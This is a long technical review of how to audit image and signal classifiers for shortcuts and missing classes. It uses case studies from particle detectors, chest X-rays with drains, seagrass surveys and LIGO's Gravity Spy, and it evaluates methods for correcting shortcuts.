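|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated events | Simulated events | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
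| Simulated events | Real events | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Simulated events with added noise | Real events | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Real events | Real events | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The network trained on simulated events missed about 318 of the 663 real protons. Kuchera and colleagues tried to make the simulated tracks more realistic by scattering random points over them. The F1 score on simulated events stayed at 1.00, but the network now labelled roughly 2,400 of the 2,689 real events as protons.

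One possible reason is that the simulated "other" events were pure noise, so a network could identify them by the absence of any track. Real "other" events can contain structure, for example from cosmic rays. A network that used this rule would make the mistakes in the third row, but it would not miss half the protons, so this can't be the whole explanation.

No picture made from the simulated events could have revealed these failures. The network classified essentially all of those events correctly, so an embedding plot would probably have shown clean clusters, and saliency maps might well have highlighted the spirals. A test on real events includes whatever the simulation left out, even if nobody knows what that is. But it does not identify the cause of a failure, and it needs reliable labels. Kuchera and colleagues could label events by eye because protons are easy to recognise in a strong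 magnetic field.

The F1 score of 0.93 came from a separate network that was never trained on simulated events. In a two-class version of the task, the researchers trained a network from scratch on a million simulated events, and it scored 0.44 on real ones. Further training on real events raised its score to 0.91. The ImageNet network reached its best performance with about 550 labelled events. However, the real training and test events came from the same experiment, so these scores could still depend on something peculiar to that experiment.

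A later classifier for carbon-12 events reached a precision of 0.99 on simulated data. *Machine learning method for 12C event classification and reconstruction* (2023) warns that the classifier may do worse on real data, because the simulation lacks the structured noise of a real detector.

### Edited inputs may be unlike anything in training

The main objection to editing inputs is that a network may react to the strangeness of the edit rather than to the missing cue. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still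 contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original drop came from their unfamiliarity.

Hooker and colleagues propose removing the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test pictures, training a new network and measuring how far accuracy falls. They compare the result with the removal of random pixels, and repeat each training run five times. In a small artificial example, only 4 of 16 features carried information, and they removed the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if those features had mattered, but with retraining it did not fall until they began to remove the useful ones.

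Retraining has a serious drawback for an audit, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The new network may use cues that the original ignored. If someone removed the tag from every horse picture, a retrained network would probably learn the horse's shape and score well, even if the original had relied entirely on the tag. The removal can also leave a clue behind, such as a horse-shaped hole that would be enough to identify a horse. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information about the class the altered pictures still contain.

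Another option is to include edited images in the classifier's training from the start. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a method called Eval-X, which trains a stand-in model while hiding random pixels with 50% probability. Developers who plan an audit early enough could instead train their own network on partly hidden images. The auditor could then hide parts of the input without making it unlike the images the network was trained on.

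A third possibility is to replace the cue with something realistic. *GANMEX* (2020) uses a generative network to produce replacement images. It reports that an occlusion method using them did better in a remove-and-retrain test than methods that replaced pixels with zeros. But a generator may change more than the cue, as happened with the backgrounds of the invented block animals, so an auditor should measure what else changed before attributing the result to the cue.

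### Groups that already lack the cue

The auditor doesn't need to edit images if the data already include some with the cue and some without. Chest X-rays are a well-studied example. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so a classifier can use it to recognise patients who have already been diagnosed.

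Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of 1,000 test X-rays. The counts below are invented.

| Group | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 400 | 384 | 96% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Among patients with a pneumothorax, the classifier predicts one for 96% of those with a drain and 55% of those without. Among patients without a pneumothorax, it predicts one for 60% of those with a drain and 2% of those without. The first difference could arise because patients with drains had larger, more obvious pneumothoraxes. That would not explain the second difference, so the third row, patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, is especially informative. It is also the smallest group, with only 50 patients, so the true accuracy there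 could plausibly be from about 26% to 54%. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, this classifier would miss almost half of the pneumothoraxes.

Real classifiers show the same pattern. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that most X-rays in the pneumothorax class contained a drain and that the classifier performed far worse on those without a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported an AUC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 for images with drains and 0.77 for images without. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it.

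In the same study's t-SNE plot, pneumothorax images were clearly separate from other scans, but pneumothorax images with and without drains largely overlapped. An auditor who coloured the dots by whether a drain was present might have concluded that the classifier hardly relied on drains.

The gap varies between models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that a classifier built on a pretrained medical model had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

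Natural groups of images are realistic, but they often differ in more than the cue. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted their horse pictures by whether they contained a hurdle, even the deep network seemed to depend on hurdles, but its saliency maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Pictures with hurdles often showed a horse head-on in mid-jump, which may have been easier to recognise. Editing the hurdles out would have been a useful second test, because edits and natural groups have different weaknesses.

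Researchers can also balance the groups for the suspected cue and retrain the classifier. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a pneumothorax classifier that performed differently on men and women. When the classifier was retrained on data balanced by the presence of drains, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The paper concluded that drains had caused much of the gap, although a smaller one could remain.

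All these comparisons require knowing which images contain the cue, and many collections don't record it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a study that trained a separate drain detector and kept only the images with very high or very low detector scores. This reduces labelling mistakes, but probably also favours images with the most obvious drains. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used a detector with 97.1% accuracy on its test set and warns that the detector's labels may still contain errors.

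Random errors in the predicted labels make a shortcut look weaker. If 10% of the images in each group belong in the other, a true difference of 20 percentage points will appear as 16. A small gap between groups based on predicted labels is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the cue.

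## Changing the classes or the training data after a check

After examining the embedding plot of NOvA's neutrino classifier, Aurisano and Whitehead suggested training on more of the complicated cosmic-ray events and no longer putting all tau neutrinos in one class. They don't report trying either change. Other teams have changed their classes after a similar check, but it is often hard to tell from their results how much this helped.

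### The two proposals for NOvA

Most cosmic rays in the detector are single muons, which the network easily separates from neutrinos. A few leave more complicated pictures, and the network is more likely to mistake these for neutrinos. A random sample of cosmic rays contains mostly single muons, so Aurisano and Whitehead suggest building a sample with a larger share of complicated events.

Adding more of the events the network gets wrong to the training data would give it more examples to learn from, but would also shift its output probabilities. Suppose that for one kind of ambiguous picture, the training data contain equal numbers of neutrinos and cosmic rays. A well-trained network gives such a picture a 50% probability of being a cosmic ray. With five times as many of these cosmic rays in the training data, it would give the same picture a probability of 5/6, or about 83%. At the same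 cut-off, the network would reject more cosmic rays, but also more real neutrinos. The physicists would have to choose a new cut-off and measure the network's performance on events in their natural proportions.

The second proposal concerns the tau label, which covers decays into an electron, a muon or a spray of other particles. Aurisano and Whitehead write that using one label for all these events needlessly confuses the network.

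Giving all taus a single label can cause errors because the final layer is linear. Suppose the feature vector has only one number, *h*. Taus that decay into muons have *h* = −1, taus that decay into electrons have *h* = 1, and neutral-current events have *h* = 0. The tau score minus the neutral-current score is a linear function of *h*, so its value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1. If the difference is positive at both ends, it is also positive at 0, and the network mislabels every neutral-current event. With two tau classes, scores of −2*h* − 1 for muon decays and 2*h* − 1 for electron decays, against a constant 0 for neutral current, classify all three groups correctly.

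In a thousand dimensions, it is also true that if a linear layer gives two feature vectors the same label, it gives that label to every vector on the straight line between them. Training can satisfy this constraint by moving the vectors for all the tau events close together, but the network then has to compute similar vectors for pictures that look quite different.

Splitting the class would take little work, because the simulation records how each tau decayed. NOvA already trains on several kinds of interaction for each flavour and adds up their probabilities, and it could do the same for decays. But extra classes can't separate pictures that are alike, and a tau that decays into a muon leaves a track and some debris, much as a muon neutrino does.

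### Open water in a seagrass classifier

Raine, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-species Seagrass Detection and Classification from Underwater Images*, changed their classes after looking at an embedding plot. They trained a network to recognise three shapes of seagrass (strappy, ferny and rounded) and a "background" class of bare seabed. They photographed seagrass beds in Moreton Bay, Australia, cut each photograph into 40 patches and gave every patch the label of its photograph. The training photographs came from 70 small areas and the test photographs from eight others. The network was 98.8% accurate on validation patches from the training areas but 88.2% on the test patches.

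The team made no saliency maps, but a t-SNE plot helped to explain the drop. The background patches formed one cluster in the training data but two in the test data. The extra cluster consisted of patches of open water, which the training data lacked. When the team removed these patches from the test set, the cluster disappeared and accuracy rose to 96%. They then split "background" into substrate (the seabed) and water and retrained the network, which reached 92.4% accuracy on the test data.

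The team seem to have let water into the test set by keeping the top row of patches from each photograph, where the camera looks out into the water. They say they discarded this row of eight patches because the distant seabed was too blurry, which should leave 32 patches per photograph. The training and validation sets together have about 31.5 per photograph, but the test set has 39.9.

The overall accuracy hides a serious failure in the new class. The table gives the recall for each class.

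| Class | Four classes, test | Five classes, validation | Five classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strappy | 95.4% | 98.7% | 95.2% |
| Ferny | 96.4% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| Rounded | 86.0% | 98.5% | 85.8% |
| Background | 77.4% | – | – |
| Substrate | – | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Water | – | 100% | 25.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 88.2% | 98.9% | 92.4% |

The new network found every water patch in the validation data but missed about three quarters of those in the test data. When it labeled a patch as water, it was right 98.2% of the time. Apparently, most of the water in the test areas did not look enough like the water in the training photographs for the network to recognize it.

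The reported figures also don't fit a single, unchanged test set. The test set had 13,378 patches, including 4,943 background patches. The four-class network missed 22.6% of the background patches, or about 1,117. With the water removed, it missed about 2% of the remaining background, which is fewer than 100 patches. The test set must therefore have contained at least about 1,020 water patches.

The five-class results imply far fewer water patches. An accuracy of 92.4% on 13,378 patches means about 1,017 errors. Based on the recalls for seagrass and substrate, about 574 of these were missed patches of those two classes, which leaves about 443 missed water patches. If these were 74.2% of all water patches, the test set had about 600.

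Raine and colleagues don't say how many water patches the test set had or where the water patches used for training came from. They may have moved some from the test set into training, which would explain the smaller number. If so, the old network would have scored about 91.4% on the reduced test set. If the test set stayed the same, the new network's accuracy, calculated from the reported recalls, would be about 90%. Either way, splitting the class raised accuracy by at most about two percentage points, less than the 4.2-point difference between the headline figures.

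The new network is scored more strictly than the old one, because calling water "substrate" counts as an error with five classes, whereas the old labels treated both as background. Counting those answers as correct could raise its score by up to about two points. It would also suit a seagrass survey better, since mistaking water for sand does little harm there.

The team had already used the test set to choose between network designs and between ways of altering the training images, and then used it again to discover the missing class. The 92.4% is therefore probably too high an estimate for other seagrass beds.

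### New classes of detector noise

The Gravity Spy project sorts noise in the two LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, in Livingston, Louisiana, and Hanford, Washington. The detectors record brief bursts of noise, called glitches, more than 10,000 times as often as signals from space. In *Gravity Spy*, Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) describe how volunteers and a neural network classify these glitches using pictures that show how strong the detector signal is at each frequency over time.

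The original classes included None of the Above, for glitches that fit no other class. During LIGO's third observing run, from April 2019 to March 2020, the network put 12.2% of the Livingston glitches it classified confidently into this class. In *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data through detector characterization*, Soni, Berry and colleagues (2021) treated this as a sign that a class was missing.

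Scattered Light glitches occur when ground motion shakes hardware that reflects stray laser light, and they typically last several seconds. But some glitches with this label lasted only about 0.3 seconds. Many glitches labeled "None of the Above" looked similar to these short ones and were most common on days with strong ground motion. The experts concluded that both groups belonged to a new class, which they named Fast Scattering.

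Staff at Livingston had noticed this noise in late 2018, and specialists in detector noise began studying it in March 2019. That same month, a volunteer proposed a class called Sparrow, later renamed Crown, which turned out to be the same noise. Volunteers collected examples with a search tool that finds glitches with similar feature vectors, which let them explore the network's feature space without a plot. Soni and colleagues describe the two discoveries as independent, which slightly overstates the case because volunteers could read the detectors' public logbooks, and one had compiled the experts' posts about this noise.

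The experts also added Low-frequency Blips, which are as short as those in the existing Blip class but mostly stay below 128 Hz. A proposed class has to be common as well as distinct. Soni and colleagues mention a suggested Falcon class that occurred only during a two-hour fault in June 2017, which was too brief to justify a separate class.

For the retraining, the experts added 400 examples of Fast Scattering, 630 Low-frequency Blips and extra examples of two older classes, and removed the None of the Above class. The old network had labelled all the added examples with more than 90% confidence, including the 400 Fast Scattering examples, which it called Scattered Light. So high confidence did not show that a glitch belonged to a known class. Zevin and colleagues dropped a plan to use the network's confident labels to decide when volunteers should advance, because some of those labels were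 wrong.

Soni and colleagues tested the retrained network on glitches chosen by much the same rules as the training examples. It gave the expected label to all 100 Fast Scattering glitches and 79 of 80 Low-frequency Blips, but this result is little evidence of how it handles less typical cases. They also used the network to reclassify a fifth of the run's data. The label changed for 42% of the Livingston glitches and 11% of the Hanford ones, and most of the changes were between the classes they expected.

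The most informative check was to train a second network with the volunteers' 265 Crown examples instead of the experts' 400. The experts' network labelled over 99% of the Crown glitches as Fast Scattering. The volunteers' network labelled only about 85% of the Fast Scattering glitches as Crown and put about 14% in the older scattering class, now called Slow Scattering. The team examined a sample of that 14% and found that the volunteers' network had mislabelled them.

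The cause was the choice of training examples. Most of the volunteers' examples came from just before the observing run and were fairly faint, with 90% of them at 7.6 to 12.2 times the noise level. The experts' examples ranged from 8.6 to 23.1. The volunteers' network was trained on few loud examples, and it made more mistakes on louder glitches. Its validation accuracy of 97.5% did not reveal the problem, because the validation images came from the same collection.

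The team also compared the labels with ground motion, which neither network receives as input. Fast Scattering and Crown glitches became more frequent when a train passed the Livingston detector on 17 February 2020. The result is more convincing for Crown, because volunteers had chosen the Crown examples mainly by appearance, while experts had deliberately looked for Fast Scattering examples on days with strong ground motion.

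Fast Scattering was the most common class at Livingston, with 27.1% of all glitches. The new labels also helped the team find two subclasses that depend on different kinds of ground motion. Bursts repeat about twice a second in one and about four times a second in the other. Engineers have since found hardware vibrations near 4 Hz that they believe cause one of these subclasses.

Removing None of the Above was risky because it had provided the first clue to the missing class, and without it the network has to put any new kind of glitch into an existing class. Soni and colleagues planned to restore it for later runs. At the start of the fourth run, volunteers could choose from 27 classes, including None of the Above, and the network used 23 of them.

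### Looking for subclasses without labels

Some teams have looked for subclasses without adding them as classes. Astronomers find supernovae and other short-lived objects by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one, but most of what remains is "bogus", such as traces of misaligned images or faulty pixels. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues trained a network to recognise the real objects (*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026). They inserted artificial supernovae into images as the real examples and labelled all the telescope's own detections as bogus, although a few were real. The network was about 92% accurate on 4,820 detections with labels based on human inspection.

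In a UMAP plot of the network's feature vectors, different kinds of bogus detection occupied different regions. One region contained pairs of bright and dark spots left by misaligned images, another contained dark spots where the subtraction had removed too much light, and a third contained faint noise. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the network can identify subclasses of bogus detections.

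This evidence is only visual. The researchers picked the example images by hand, warn that their positions on the plot are approximate, and don't report how many detections in each region fit the description. They also don't compare the plot with one from an untrained network, which might separate bright spots from dark ones just as well. New classes may be unnecessary here, because astronomers mainly want to know whether an object is real. The subclasses could still help trace errors. For instance, if most false alarms came from misaligned images, it would make sense to improve the alignment.

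Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations*, tested whether saliency maps help to find subclasses. They took three datasets of signals, each with 8 or 11 known classes, merged the classes in each dataset into two, and trained a network to tell the two apart. They then grouped the signals within each merged class and compared the groups with the original classes. Their method forms the groups using both the signals and their saliency maps, whereas SpRAy uses only the maps.

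The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the groups match the original classes perfectly and about 0 for random groups.

| Merged class | Signals only | Signals and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures, first class | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hand gestures, second class | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Insect sounds, first class | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Insect sounds, second class | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Simulated signals, first class | 0.65 | 0.65 |
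| Simulated signals, second class | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The maps improved the grouping in five of the six cases. But the method estimated only three groups in each of the two sets of insect sounds, which contained six and five classes. An auditor should therefore not take the number of groups as the number of subclasses.

Bohne and colleagues also asked a language model to match each group's average signal to written descriptions of the original classes. It correctly identified 10 of the 27 classes with the maps and 7 without them, while guessing would have identified about two. They write that using the maps gave better results in five of six cases, but their table shows better results in four, the same result in one and a worse result in one.

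### Correcting a shortcut without new classes

Adding a class is often the wrong fix when a classifier relies on a shortcut. A class for "horse with tag", for example, would not teach the network anything about horses. Delzer and Bender review methods that try instead to make a network ignore the shortcut cue.

One approach is to penalise saliency in the wrong place. Someone marks the pixels that should not matter, such as the corner with the tag, and training minimises

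classification loss + λ × Σ (saliency of pixel i)²,

where the sum runs over the marked pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This can't help with a stain or skin texture, which covers the same pixels as the intended cue. A network can also satisfy a penalty on gradients without ignoring the tag, because the gradient is zero wherever the score has levelled off.

The auditor can also look for the cue in the feature vectors. To do this, the auditor takes images from one class, subtracts the average feature vector of those without the cue from the average of those with it, and scales the result to length 1. The resulting vector *v* gives the direction that represents the cue. The images come from a single class because otherwise *v* would also reflect the difference between horses and other pictures.

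A method called P-ClArC then gives every image the same amount of the cue:

*h′* = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v* + (*v* · *z*)*v*,

where *z* is the average feature vector of images without the cue. Suppose *v* = (1, 0) and *z* = (0.2, 0.5). A tagged horse at (3, 1) and an untagged one at (0.1, 1) both move to (0.2, 1), so the final layer can no longer tell them apart.

The projection also removes anything else that lies along *v*. If the network represented a horse's shape by the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection would set the first number to zero and shorten the shape signal by a fifth. Delzer and Bender warn that the method can therefore harm performance on images without the cue, especially when there is little data.

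A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the feature vectors in place and trains the network to ignore the direction *v*. When applied to the final layer, it adds a penalty based on (*w*(A) · *v*)², which pushes the weights for class A toward being perpendicular to *v*.

Rebalancing changes the training data or how much each group counts in training. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, using equal numbers of images from every combination of class and cue. It assumes that the network already computes the intended feature but gives it too little weight. The smallest group limits the size of the new training set. In the invented chest-drain example, the four groups contain 400, 100, 50 and 450 X-rays, so DFR could use only 50 from each.

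Group DRO keeps all the images but gives more weight to groups on which the network does badly. A large network may then memorise the few images in a small group. Neither method would work on the invented horse collection, which has no tagged pictures without a horse.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) can fill such an empty group. For each training image, a program generates a slightly altered version that the network classifies differently. A person then checks whether the true class has changed too. If the program added the agency's tag to a landscape and the network classified the result as "horse", the person would label it "no horse". The developers would then add the altered picture to the training data and retrain the network. In experiments, an unbiased model can replace the person, but developers who already had such a model would have little need to correct the old one.

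### When nobody knows the true groups

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, DFR, Group DRO and CFKD on deliberately difficult datasets, both synthetic and real, which were small and in which the cue almost always went with the class. In one, the task was to recognise smiling faces, and a watermark was usually bolder on the smiling ones. Their validation sets had very few images that broke the pattern, as a developer's would in practice, whereas earlier tests of such methods often had plenty.

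Every method except CFKD requires labels marking which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore ran each of the other four twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy. The results with true labels show the best a method can achieve, while the SpRAy labels are closer to what an auditor would have.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD improved the networks most consistently. Bender helped develop CFKD and the program that generates its altered pictures, so a comparison by another team would be useful.

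The need for group labels was a serious obstacle, because labelling by hand is often impractical and SpRAy works poorly on very small groups. Even a few labelling errors can ruin such a group. If SpRAy assigned 10% of the horse pictures to the wrong group, about 48 of the 475 tagged horses would join the untagged group, and 2 or 3 of the 25 untagged ones would leave it. Roughly two thirds of the "untagged" group would then be tagged, and rebalancing the groups would do little to correct the network.

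Delzer and Bender also found that validation data was unreliable for choosing a method's settings because such images were scarce. A validation set with 200 of the invented horses would include about ten untagged ones, so one picture would change the accuracy for that group by about ten percentage points. Developers could easily choose a setting that made the network worse.

### How to judge a change

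Developers need fresh test data to judge a change, because the change will tend to look better than it is on the data that suggested it. For the seagrass classifier, this would mean photographs from other beds. More patches from the same eight areas would add little, because neighbouring patches look alike. Gravity Spy could be tested on glitches from a later observing run if experts labelled a random sample of them.

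The developers should report results for each class and score the old and new classifiers on the same labels, because splitting a class adds possible errors and merging classes removes some. For the seagrass networks, a fair comparison would merge substrate and water back into background, then report separately how much of the water each network misclassified as seagrass.

When an update changes both the classes and the training data, a control can show which change made the difference. Raine and colleagues gave their network both a new label and its first training images of water. The control would be a four-class network trained on the same water images, labelled "background". If it did equally well, the extra class would be unnecessary. The Gravity Spy update also combined several changes. At Hanford, some glitches moved from Extremely Loud to Slow Scattering, probably because of the 150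 Slow Scattering examples experts had added, not the new classes.

Both versions need several training runs because the random seed alone can change the result. If five control networks scored between 90.8% and 92.1%, a single new network at 92.4% would be weak evidence of an improvement.

Finally, the auditor should repeat the audit on the retrained network, which may have replaced one shortcut with another. A better-looking plot is not enough to rule out problems. After splitting the background class, Raine and colleagues drew new t-SNE plots and saw five distinct clusters, but the network missed three quarters of the water in the test data. Colouring the dots by predicted class would have shown the problem.

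Saliency maps are also weaker evidence if the correction trained the network to produce maps that look right. A better test is to change the cue again and count how many predictions change. After a successful correction, pasting in the horse photo agency's tag should change about as many predictions as pasting in a different logo.
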